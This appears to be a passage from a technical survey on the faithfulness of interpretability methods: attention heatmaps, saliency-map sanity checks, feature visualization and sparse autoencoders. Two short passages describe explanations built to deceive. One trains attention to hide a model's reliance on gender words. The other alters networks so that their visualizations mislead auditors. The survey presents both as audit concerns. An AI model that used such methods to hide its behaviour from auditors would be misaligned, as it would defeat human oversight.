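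### Why the weights often mattered so little

Tutek and Šnajder examined the word scores directly in an ordinary LSTM and found texts in which nearly every hidden state, taken alone, gave almost the same prediction as the whole text. On AG News, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887 when the prediction was correct. They attribute this to training, which rewards the network only for classifying the text and doesn't force the hidden state at a word to keep information about that word.

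They tested this by adding a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. On AG News, the average probability fell to 0.615, and shuffling the attention weights now lowered F1 by 14.6 points (on a scale of 100) instead of 3.9. On IMDB, the drop from shuffling grew from 13.4 points to 43.3, while performance without shuffling fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. The insensitivity that Jain and Wallace observed therefore comes partly from how people train these networks, and a small change in training can reduce it.

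The figures for ordinary LSTMs also support the complaint about disconnected weights. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced a trained network's attention with equal weights on IMDB, its score fell by 10 points. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a network with equal weights from the start, and it scored only 2.3 points below the one with learned attention. A network can therefore depend heavily on the attention weights it learned, even when one trained with equal weights would score almost as well.

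In preliminary experiments with deeper encoders, the weights mattered less. With three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling them lowered the score on IMDB by 1.4 points. This fits the explanation, because each added layer mixes information between words again before the model applies attention.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked a different question, whether more informative hidden states receive more attention, and reached a more favorable conclusion. They measured informativeness as mutual information, which is how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the model's output. The more informative states did receive more attention in a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, the type used in most of the experiments above. Scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use,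 did less well, and the order was unreliable when the weights were close together. These results don't contradict Jain and Wallace, because attention may correctly pick out an informative hidden state while the information in that state may have come from words other than the one the heatmap colors.

Tutek and Šnajder recount two other papers from the period that add to the case against heatmaps. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), tested whether attention weights match inputs' effects on the prediction, and concluded that the weights are not a fail-safe indicator of importance. Pruthi and colleagues, in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added a training penalty that kept attention away from chosen words without hurting accuracy. A developer could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on words that reveal a person's gender, for example.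 Such deception takes deliberate training, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, but an auditor still can't take a harmless-looking heatmap as proof that a model ignores certain words.

### Weight, length and direction

Transformer attention heads also compute weighted sums, so the same problem arises there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as the sum of α·f(**x**) over all tokens, where f is a learned transformation of the token's vector **x**. A heatmap shows α but not f(**x**). If f(**x**) is a very short vector, the token contributes little even with a large weight.

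For example, suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a separator, a marker between two passages, and 0.2 on "Jordan". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each transformed vector be a single number, −1 for the separator and 10 for "Jordan". The head's output is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. There are then three ways to color the same two tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Signed share of the output |
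|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.67 |
| "Jordan" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.67 |

The separator has four times the attention weight of "Jordan", but once length is included, "Jordan" contributes two and a half times as much as the separator. The last column divides each contribution by the output, and there the separator's contribution points in the opposite direction to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found differences of this size in BERT, an early transformer language model, when they ran it on 992 Wikipedia passages. In the head where vector lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large attention weights on its separator token, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The lengths help explain this, because the separator's vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank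 correlation of −0.69), so its contribution was generally small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06.

BERT's transformed vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with a word's frequency rank, where common words rank first, while attention weight had a correlation of 0.06. BERT thus plays down common words, but a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show this.

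Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention to match German words with English ones in a translation model. How they read the grid affected the error rate more than including the lengths did. When they assigned each row to the English word the model was about to produce, the best layer had an error rate of 47.7%. When they assigned each row to the word the model had just received, the best layer's error rate fell to 29.8%. Including the lengths reduced it further, to 25.0%.

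An attention weight can't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction, because it is never negative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed or masked the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. It became more confident in 31% of cases on the Yelp review dataset, 28% on AG News and 40% on a set of questions about images. In those cases, the highlighted input had been evidence against the answer. In one restaurant review that the model judged negative, attention gave positive weights to both "good service" and "horrible garbage", although the phrases support opposite judgments.

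Weighting attention by length had the same flaw. Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Some improvement was to be expected because a gradient also estimates how the output responds to a change. Removing part of an input can make it unnatural, but Liu and colleagues averaged over three removal methods, so this is unlikely to explain all of the violations. Their tests included transformers as well as recurrent and convolutional networks.

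Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine weight, length and direction in one number. For a token with transformed vector **v** and an attention output **o**, they define:

contribution = α · (‖**v**‖ / ‖**o**‖) · cos(**o**, **v**)

The cosine is negative when a token's vector points away from the output vector. The contributions add up to 1 and appear in the last column of the "Jordan" example.

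To compare contribution weights with simpler measures, they set the vectors of each measure's highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. A good measure should pick the tokens whose removal does the most damage. In four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights did worst. Including vector length improved the ranking, and including direction improved it most. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little damage, and contribution weights again performed best.

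In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in contributions. The figure is low largely because the first token is an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. Without the first token, the weights accounted for 44.9%, and weight combined with direction accounted for 83.4%. These percentages show how far a heatmap departs from the paper's own measure of contribution, so the removal experiment is better evidence that the measure tracks importance.

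The first token still matters, though many researchers had regarded sinks as a harmless place for a head to put unneeded attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, and that shrinking it toward zero steadily worsened the model's predictions. They argue that it cancels out many small, unhelpful contributions. Heatmaps overstate what the first token adds to the output, but leaving it out of them would hide a real function.

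### What carries over to current language models

The 2019 correlation and shuffling results come from networks with one attention layer on top of an LSTM. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and information also reaches the output by routes that bypass any particular head. No single set of attention weights determines the output, so researchers can't repeat the original tests unchanged on a transformer or assume they would give the same numbers.

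The reasons for those results do apply to transformers. A head's output depends on the vectors it weights as well as on the weights themselves, and every layer mixes information between tokens. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), people who see attention from "Labradoodle" to "dog" and conclude that the head represents kinds of dog are assuming that the vector at each position still stands for the original word, and that the weight measures how important the relation is. The first assumption failed in the *HeadVis* example of a head attending from "Ivory" to "a", since "a" had come to hold information about Zambia. That assumption is safest in a model's first layer, before any mixing has taken place.

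The brightest word in a heatmap therefore isn't always the main reason for a prediction, in either LSTMs or transformers. Attention weights do still show where a head reads from, and apart from the first token they accounted for almost half of the variation in contributions in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score input tokens by how consistently they receive the highest attention across layers. They report that the scores are about as faithful as those of more complex methods, with 22% less memory and 30% less delay. This supports using attention as a fast, low-memory first estimate of importance, though being comparable to other methods doesn't make it accurate.

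Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether giving certain tokens more attention changes how well a transformer uses its context. In four small language models, they added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but the increase had no effect on GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed preliminary signs of harm, and OPT-1.3B showed mixed effects that roughly canceled out.

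Some of these words do matter, since replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B with a neutral token did more damage than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words help through the information in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they receive matters little. The evidence is modest. In OPT-1.3B, a 16% rise in average attention was an increase from only 0.0113 to 0.0131. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions apart, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The Llama experiments used only two random seeds.

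The same paper contains a good example of a misleading plot. Average attention fell steeply with distance and then leveled off, but at exactly 100 tokens it jumped. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose to more than three times its value at five tokens. The jump came from how the researchers had sampled positions. The token 100 places back could be the first token in the text, which is an attention sink. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the jump for a special mechanism for retrieving distant information. The researchers excluded that distance from their analysis.

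Even an accurate, repeatable attention pattern may be unrelated to the behavior a researcher wants to explain. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why a language model sometimes uses a word after being told not to, as when a prompt asks for the capital of France but forbids the answer "Paris". A plausible explanation is that naming the word draws the model's attention to it. Rana gave 2,500 such prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word in 624 cases, and in 89.6% of these failures the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not".

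The same pattern appeared in 92.6% of the successes, so it can't explain why the model failed, even though the figure for failures looks like strong support for the idea on its own. The first version of the paper classified failures without checking how common their supposed signs were among successes, and Rana added the comparison in a revision. These figures average over all heads and layers, so a particular head might still behave differently. A measure that doesn't use attention separated the two groups to some extent. The instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27.2% of failures, compared with 12.8% of successes.

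## Visual explanations tested on untrained and altered networks

In Rana's study, an attention pattern that seemed to explain the model's failures was about as common among its successes. A null baseline provides the same kind of check for a visual explanation. If a saliency map outlines the horse in a photograph just as well after a researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers, the outline is not evidence that the network has learned what horses look like.

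For example, suppose the viewer starts out 50% confident that the network has learned the shape of a horse, and 90% of networks that have learned it would produce an outline. If 90% of networks that haven't learned it would also produce one, seeing the outline should leave the viewer at 50%. If only 10% would, seeing it should raise the viewer's confidence to 90%.

A method that fails this check may still produce a correct map, since a trained network could be using the horse's outline, but the map can't show that the network does so. Passing the check shows that the map depends on the weights, which is much weaker than showing that it is faithful.

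### Saliency maps and random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this comparison on several popular methods. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, block by block from the output back until no trained weights remained. They did the same with small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. At each stage they compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

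All of these methods begin with gradients but process them differently:

| Method | What the map shows | After randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the score changes with each pixel | Changes |
| GradCAM | Regions that matter in the last convolutional layer | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values dropped on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |
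| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a blank image and the real one, times the pixel's difference from blank | Looks similar, but signs change |

The last two rows are the most instructive for anyone who reads maps by eye. In one example, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks. Yet when they kept the signs of the values, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The correlation stayed much higher when they ignored the signs.

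Multiplying the gradient by the input explains the mismatch. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient is. On a stroke pixel with the value 1, a trained gradient of 0.5 gives 0.5 and a random gradient of −0.6 gives −0.6. A map that colors pixels by strength and ignores sign will show the digit in both cases, because it mostly shows the input.

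Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7. The networks memorized these labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on their training pictures but doing no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. Their guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive importance to most of a digit's strokes. Because these networks had learned which arbitrary label went with which picture, this test is a narrower one, and a map that looks the same despite the shuffling is uninformative about how the pictures relate to their true labels. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map of a medical scan looked the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it couldn't have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

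"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no training data and no neural network, but its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

A small network shows where the edges may come from. It slides one 3 × 3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. Neighboring pixels in a plain area have the same pattern of positive results, so they get the same gradient, which changes only where the pattern does, as it does at an edge. This happens even when the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper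 networks, though they don't prove it.

People also notice edges in a picture. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that maps that emphasize edges will therefore tend to match human expectations, and so supply "the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not they describe the network.

### Disputes about the randomization test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail the sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. The photographs used to train Inception v3 have a milder version of this problem because most show one centered object.

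The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and what the test pictures look like. Similar maps may therefore result from the pictures rather than from a defect in the method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere an untrained one would not. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. The correct label was always the object from the first group. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy. In their example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one that hadn't been trained on the pairs. Guided backpropagation also gave different maps for trained and random networks when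 the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

These results refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned. They provide less support for its maps of ordinary photographs. If a trained and an untrained network give the same outline of a bird, a viewer still can't tell from the outline which network produced it, even if the outlines match because the photograph contains only a bird. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, because the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass on their tasks.

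A different objection concerns how researchers measure the similarity of two maps. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches in the same position. For patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are small constants. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that unrelated noise has a covariance of about 0, which makes the right-hand factor tiny. With variances of 1 and C₂ = 0.01, that factor is about 0.005, compared with about 0.50 if the maps had a covariance of 0.5. Low similarity after randomization counts as success, so a program that drew fresh noise every time, without using the image or the network, would get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients in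 deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good performance.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing only the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. When they randomized the upper layers of VGG-16, an image network, lakes, skin and grass remained unimportant in the maps. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer unchanged. Randomizing a layer of ResNet-34 left its scores for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map of that network should not change completely.

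This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change when some layers are random. It explains less about the final stage of the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, where every layer was random and guided backpropagation still gave much the same map.

In an occlusion test, Binder and colleagues replaced parts of an image with blurred copies and checked whether the regions marked as important affected the prediction most. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomization test. A map can track a prediction well and also change little when the weights change. But the occlusion test doesn't settle which methods are most faithful. Blurring an object usually makes it harder to recognize, so a map that merely traced the main object might also do well.

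Later papers have tried to fix the test. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets a threshold for when two maps count as similar, based on an earlier experiment in which people rated the similarity of image pairs. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex a map becomes after full randomization.

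The original version is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new vision transformer, finds low similarity after randomization, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This conclusion goes too far because, as the noise example shows, we would expect low similarity from a useless map as well as a faithful one.

### The gray square

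Synthesized images raise a related problem, because the input that activates a neuron most strongly may look nothing like the inputs that usually activate it. *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* (Huszár, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that detects static, the random speckle on an untuned television.

Treat a 100 × 100 grayscale image as 10,000 numbers, where 0 means medium gray. To make static, draw each number independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability density of an image x is then proportional to exp(−r²/2), where

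r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀₀²

The density is highest for a plain gray square, where every number is 0. Its density is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that of a typical image of static, or about 1 followed by 2,171 zeros. If the neuron's activation rises with density, a program that searches for the input that activates it most will produce the gray square.

But random draws almost never come close to the gray square. Each squared number averages 1, so r² averages 10,000. According to the manual for the statistics program Stan, r² follows a chi-square distribution, so its standard deviation is √20,000, or about 141. The distance r is therefore close to 100, and more than 99% of images have a distance between 98 and 102. There are far more possible images at a distance of 100 than near 0, which outweighs the lower density of each one. Huszár compares the distribution to a soap bubble because nearly all of it lies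 in a thin shell.

The gray square also doesn't show which kind of noise the neuron detects. A neuron that detects blurry noise, in which neighboring pixels tend to match, could have the same gray square as its best input.

A weakness of the example is that, for plain static, density depends only on r, so a neuron that measured only density would respond equally to a photograph with the same r. A useful static detector would also have to measure something else, and its best input might not be gray, though Huszár claims only that it "may" be.

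Huszár was responding to *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article that developed ways to synthesize images and displayed them beside photographs that activated the same neurons. The gray square shows that a mismatch between the two doesn't mean the neuron detects something other than what the photographs suggest, since the neuron in the example does respond to static.

### A feather detector that displays a donut

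Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built working networks whose synthesized images were unrelated to how their units responded to photographs. They started with Inception-V1, a predecessor of Inception v3, and added a unit, A, that behaves like a feather unit, F, on photographs and like a donut unit, D, on synthesized images.

The circuit relies on a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images. This is an easy distinction, because the synthesis program starts from random noise and its images look artificial at every step. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to:

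A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Suppose k is 1,000, F is 7 and D is 2. For a photograph, E is 1, so the donut term is 0 and A is 7, the same as the feather unit. During synthesis, E is 0, so the feather term is 0 and A is 2, the same as the donut unit. The program can then raise A only by making the image more like a donut, so it draws a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits throughout the last layer, so that every unit displayed another unit's image. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the donut unit with one that responded to any pattern they chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

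They also altered another network, ResNet-50, to produce misleading visualizations without using a classifier. Synthesized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stayed at 0 until activations rose above the range seen with photographs. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical synthesized images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

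These images, like the heatmaps that Pruthi and colleagues trained to mislead, are mainly a concern for audits, where a company might give a regulator a network it has altered.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have a similar problem by comparing activations inside an unmodified Inception-V1. They used the units in its last layer, each of which represents a known class. If a synthesized image for the cat unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers that photographs of cats do.

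The researchers scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant no more similar than photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network's layers, then rose in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a synthesized cat were about as similar to those for real cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were.

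Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference in early layers is harmless, because a synthesized image can have odd colors and textures and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, since researchers describe units there as detecting parts of objects. The experiment shows that a recognizable synthesized cat can activate the cat unit through different processing from real cats, so the image is weak evidence about how the network processes real cats. It covers only one synthesis method and one network's final layer, so it doesn't show that images made for units in the middle of a network are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized images for exploration, not confirmation.

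### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a synthesized image is guaranteed to reveal how a unit behaves. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns a number. They assume an ideal synthesis program that finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and returns both images and their activation values. The viewer then tries to predict the value of f for other images.

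A viewer who always guesses halfway between a unit's lowest and highest activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. The paper proves that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same extreme images and values that responds so differently to other images that the viewer must predict badly for at least one of the two units. The viewer also can't be sure whether a new image will produce an activation closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

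The result holds even for quite simple functions. Take an "image" with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g reach their maximum, 1, when both pixels are 1, and their minimum, 0, when both pixels are 0, so their synthesized images are identical. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The image shows that both pixels raise the output, but not that f depends mostly on x₁ and g mostly on x₂.

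The exceptions in the paper require strong prior knowledge of the function. If the viewer knows that it is constant, or that it is a straight line with only one input, the extremes determine it completely. If the viewer knows that it changes only slowly as the image changes, they can at least tell whether its value for a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

These theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't show that synthesized images are useless. They concern the worst possible unit, and training may rarely produce such a unit. They also assume that the viewer sees only the extreme images and their activations, while in practice people can also look at ordinary photographs or synthesize several different images for one unit. Experiments with people are needed to test whether such pictures help them predict what a unit does.

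### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers can't judge tens of thousands of features by eye, so they often rely on automated labels, scored by how well each one predicts where its feature activates. Random directions in the language model BERT can have convincing top-activating examples, which was already a reason to doubt that high scores are evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found concepts a language model learned.

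Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, sometimes keeping the trained token embeddings. As a control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

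For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a language model label them. They then marked tokens in passages, some where the feature had activated and some where it hadn't, and asked the language model to judge from the label which marks were correct. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The paper's title is therefore broader than its results, but the scores' failure to separate trained from random versions of the larger models matters more for current practice. The reason the gap narrowed in larger models is uncertain. Heap and colleagues gave every SAE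 64 times as many features as the model's activations have dimensions, so larger models had larger dictionaries. They suggest that the larger dictionaries made the features more specific and easier to label.

A random model can have features that are easy to label because it still processes each token consistently. Every "court" starts as the same list of numbers, and random layers scramble that list but leave it recognizable. An SAE can find a direction that activates on "court", and the label "the word 'court'" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, since most words and concepts are rare, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it. Their small artificial examples show that this could happen, but they do not determine the actual cause.

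A high label score therefore shows that the label describes when the feature activates. This is useful to know, but the pattern may come from the text, so the score doesn't show that the model learned the concept.

To look for a difference that the label scores missed, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top-activating examples, the entropy is:

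H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that activates only on "court" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to ideas that many words can express. In the random models, it tended to stay low.

High entropy isn't a sign of learning by itself, because the control had high entropy too. Its features were spread over many tokens for the simple reason that they had no consistent connection to any token. The combination is more informative:

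| Model | Label scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similarly high in large models | Low |
| Trained, but with noise for every token | Near guessing | High |

Only the trained model had labels that worked and features that went beyond single words. Heap and colleagues note that entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly. A feature for five spellings of one word would have higher entropy than a feature for just one spelling, without being much more abstract.

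The overlap may also be specific to text. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces, can occur in many different board positions, so it is less likely than a word to be explicit in the input.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

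Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the encoder as usual. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

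They trained these SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, and summarized the comparison with these figures:

| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

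Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. That is right, but the "random" baselines are not fully random. All of them learned something from a trained model's activations, which contain information about sentiment, facts and much else that even a poor dictionary can preserve.

The soft-frozen baseline has the most freedom. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to the starting one. This is far above chance, so a soft-frozen feature could respond strongly to a real concept. The baseline's success is therefore poor evidence that learned directions don't matter.

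The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. Then they trained four SAE designs, setting the number of features and the sparsity to match the data.

When every feature was equally common, three of the designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK's success shows that the problem was solvable, so the other three failed because of their designs or training. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four designs reconstructed about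 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%.

The uneven frequencies help explain how so few features can account for so much of the data. In this dataset, the most common tenth of the features provides about 63% of all feature occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the data while missing nearly all of the rare features, which may be the ones an investigator is looking for. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data, which is more crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs for Gemma used 160 features at a time in 2,304 dimensions in the main comparison.

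How seriously to take the small gaps in the table depends on how precise the benchmarks are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored a published SAE for the same layer of Gemma five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Chanin used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for automated labels, so a gap of 0.03 is probably real, although small. For concept detection, it was 0.035 with one feature and 0.012 with five, so the same gap could be noise in the one-feature test and real in the five-feature test. These thresholds don't include variation between training runs, which would make them larger.

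The benchmarks also often fail to distinguish SAEs that are all fully trained. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Two other benchmarks test whether removing selected features affects only the intended concept. When many features were removed, their scores got worse as training went on. A near tie between a trained SAE and a partly random one may therefore mean that the SAEs are about equally good, or that the benchmark is too coarse to separate them. The most reliable benchmark in Chanin's audit measures concept detection on 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the standard version.

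## Top-activating examples checked against wider data

The labels that researchers score in these benchmarks usually come from a unit's top-activating examples. These examples can hide how the unit behaves on other inputs, as with the imaginary unit whose ten strongest passages were all about basketball. They often look tidy because the most extreme inputs in a dataset tend to resemble one another. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, reports that most methods for describing neurons then reduce these examples to a single description.

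Texts from the rest of a neuron's range can differ from its top-activating examples. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared texts from the low, middle and high parts of a neuron's range in a Llama model and found that their content varied. Some neurons also carry information at the bottom of their range. Many neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire steadily by default, and certain images push them below that baseline. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) explains that the most activating images show only half of what such a neuron encodes. BERT's neurons can also take negative values, but the features of a typical SAE can't go below zero. The evidence missing from an SAE feature's top-activating examples is therefore in its weak activations and in texts where it doesn't fire.

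### Too narrow and too broad

Suppose a neuron is labeled "days of the week". The label is too narrow if the neuron also fires on months, and too broad if it fires on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". A list of top examples can show that the label is too narrow if some months rank near the top, but it can't show that the label is too broad, because the neuron fired on every text in the list.

Two measures separate these errors:

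precision = texts that fit the label and activate the unit / all texts that fit the label

recall = texts that fit the label and activate the unit / all texts that activate the unit

Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. Common ways of checking labels differ in which error they catch, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describe:

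| Check | Catches narrow labels | Catches broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| People rate how well the label fits the top examples | Only if exceptions rank near the top | No |
| A language model judges whether the label fits activating and random passages | Yes | Only if they are very broad |
| A language model writes new texts from the label, and researchers see whether the unit fires | No | Yes |

Even a large dataset may lack the text that would show that a label is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the dataset without "Hello", the feature will probably get the label "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score.

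### Three readings of one BERT neuron

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked text from three sources by how strongly it activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 Quora questions, the top ones asked what particular songs meant. Among 58,645 Wikipedia passages, the top ones began with dates, such as "On 20 August 2010". In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list suggests a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

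To see how often this happens, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern shared by at least three of them. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

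| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
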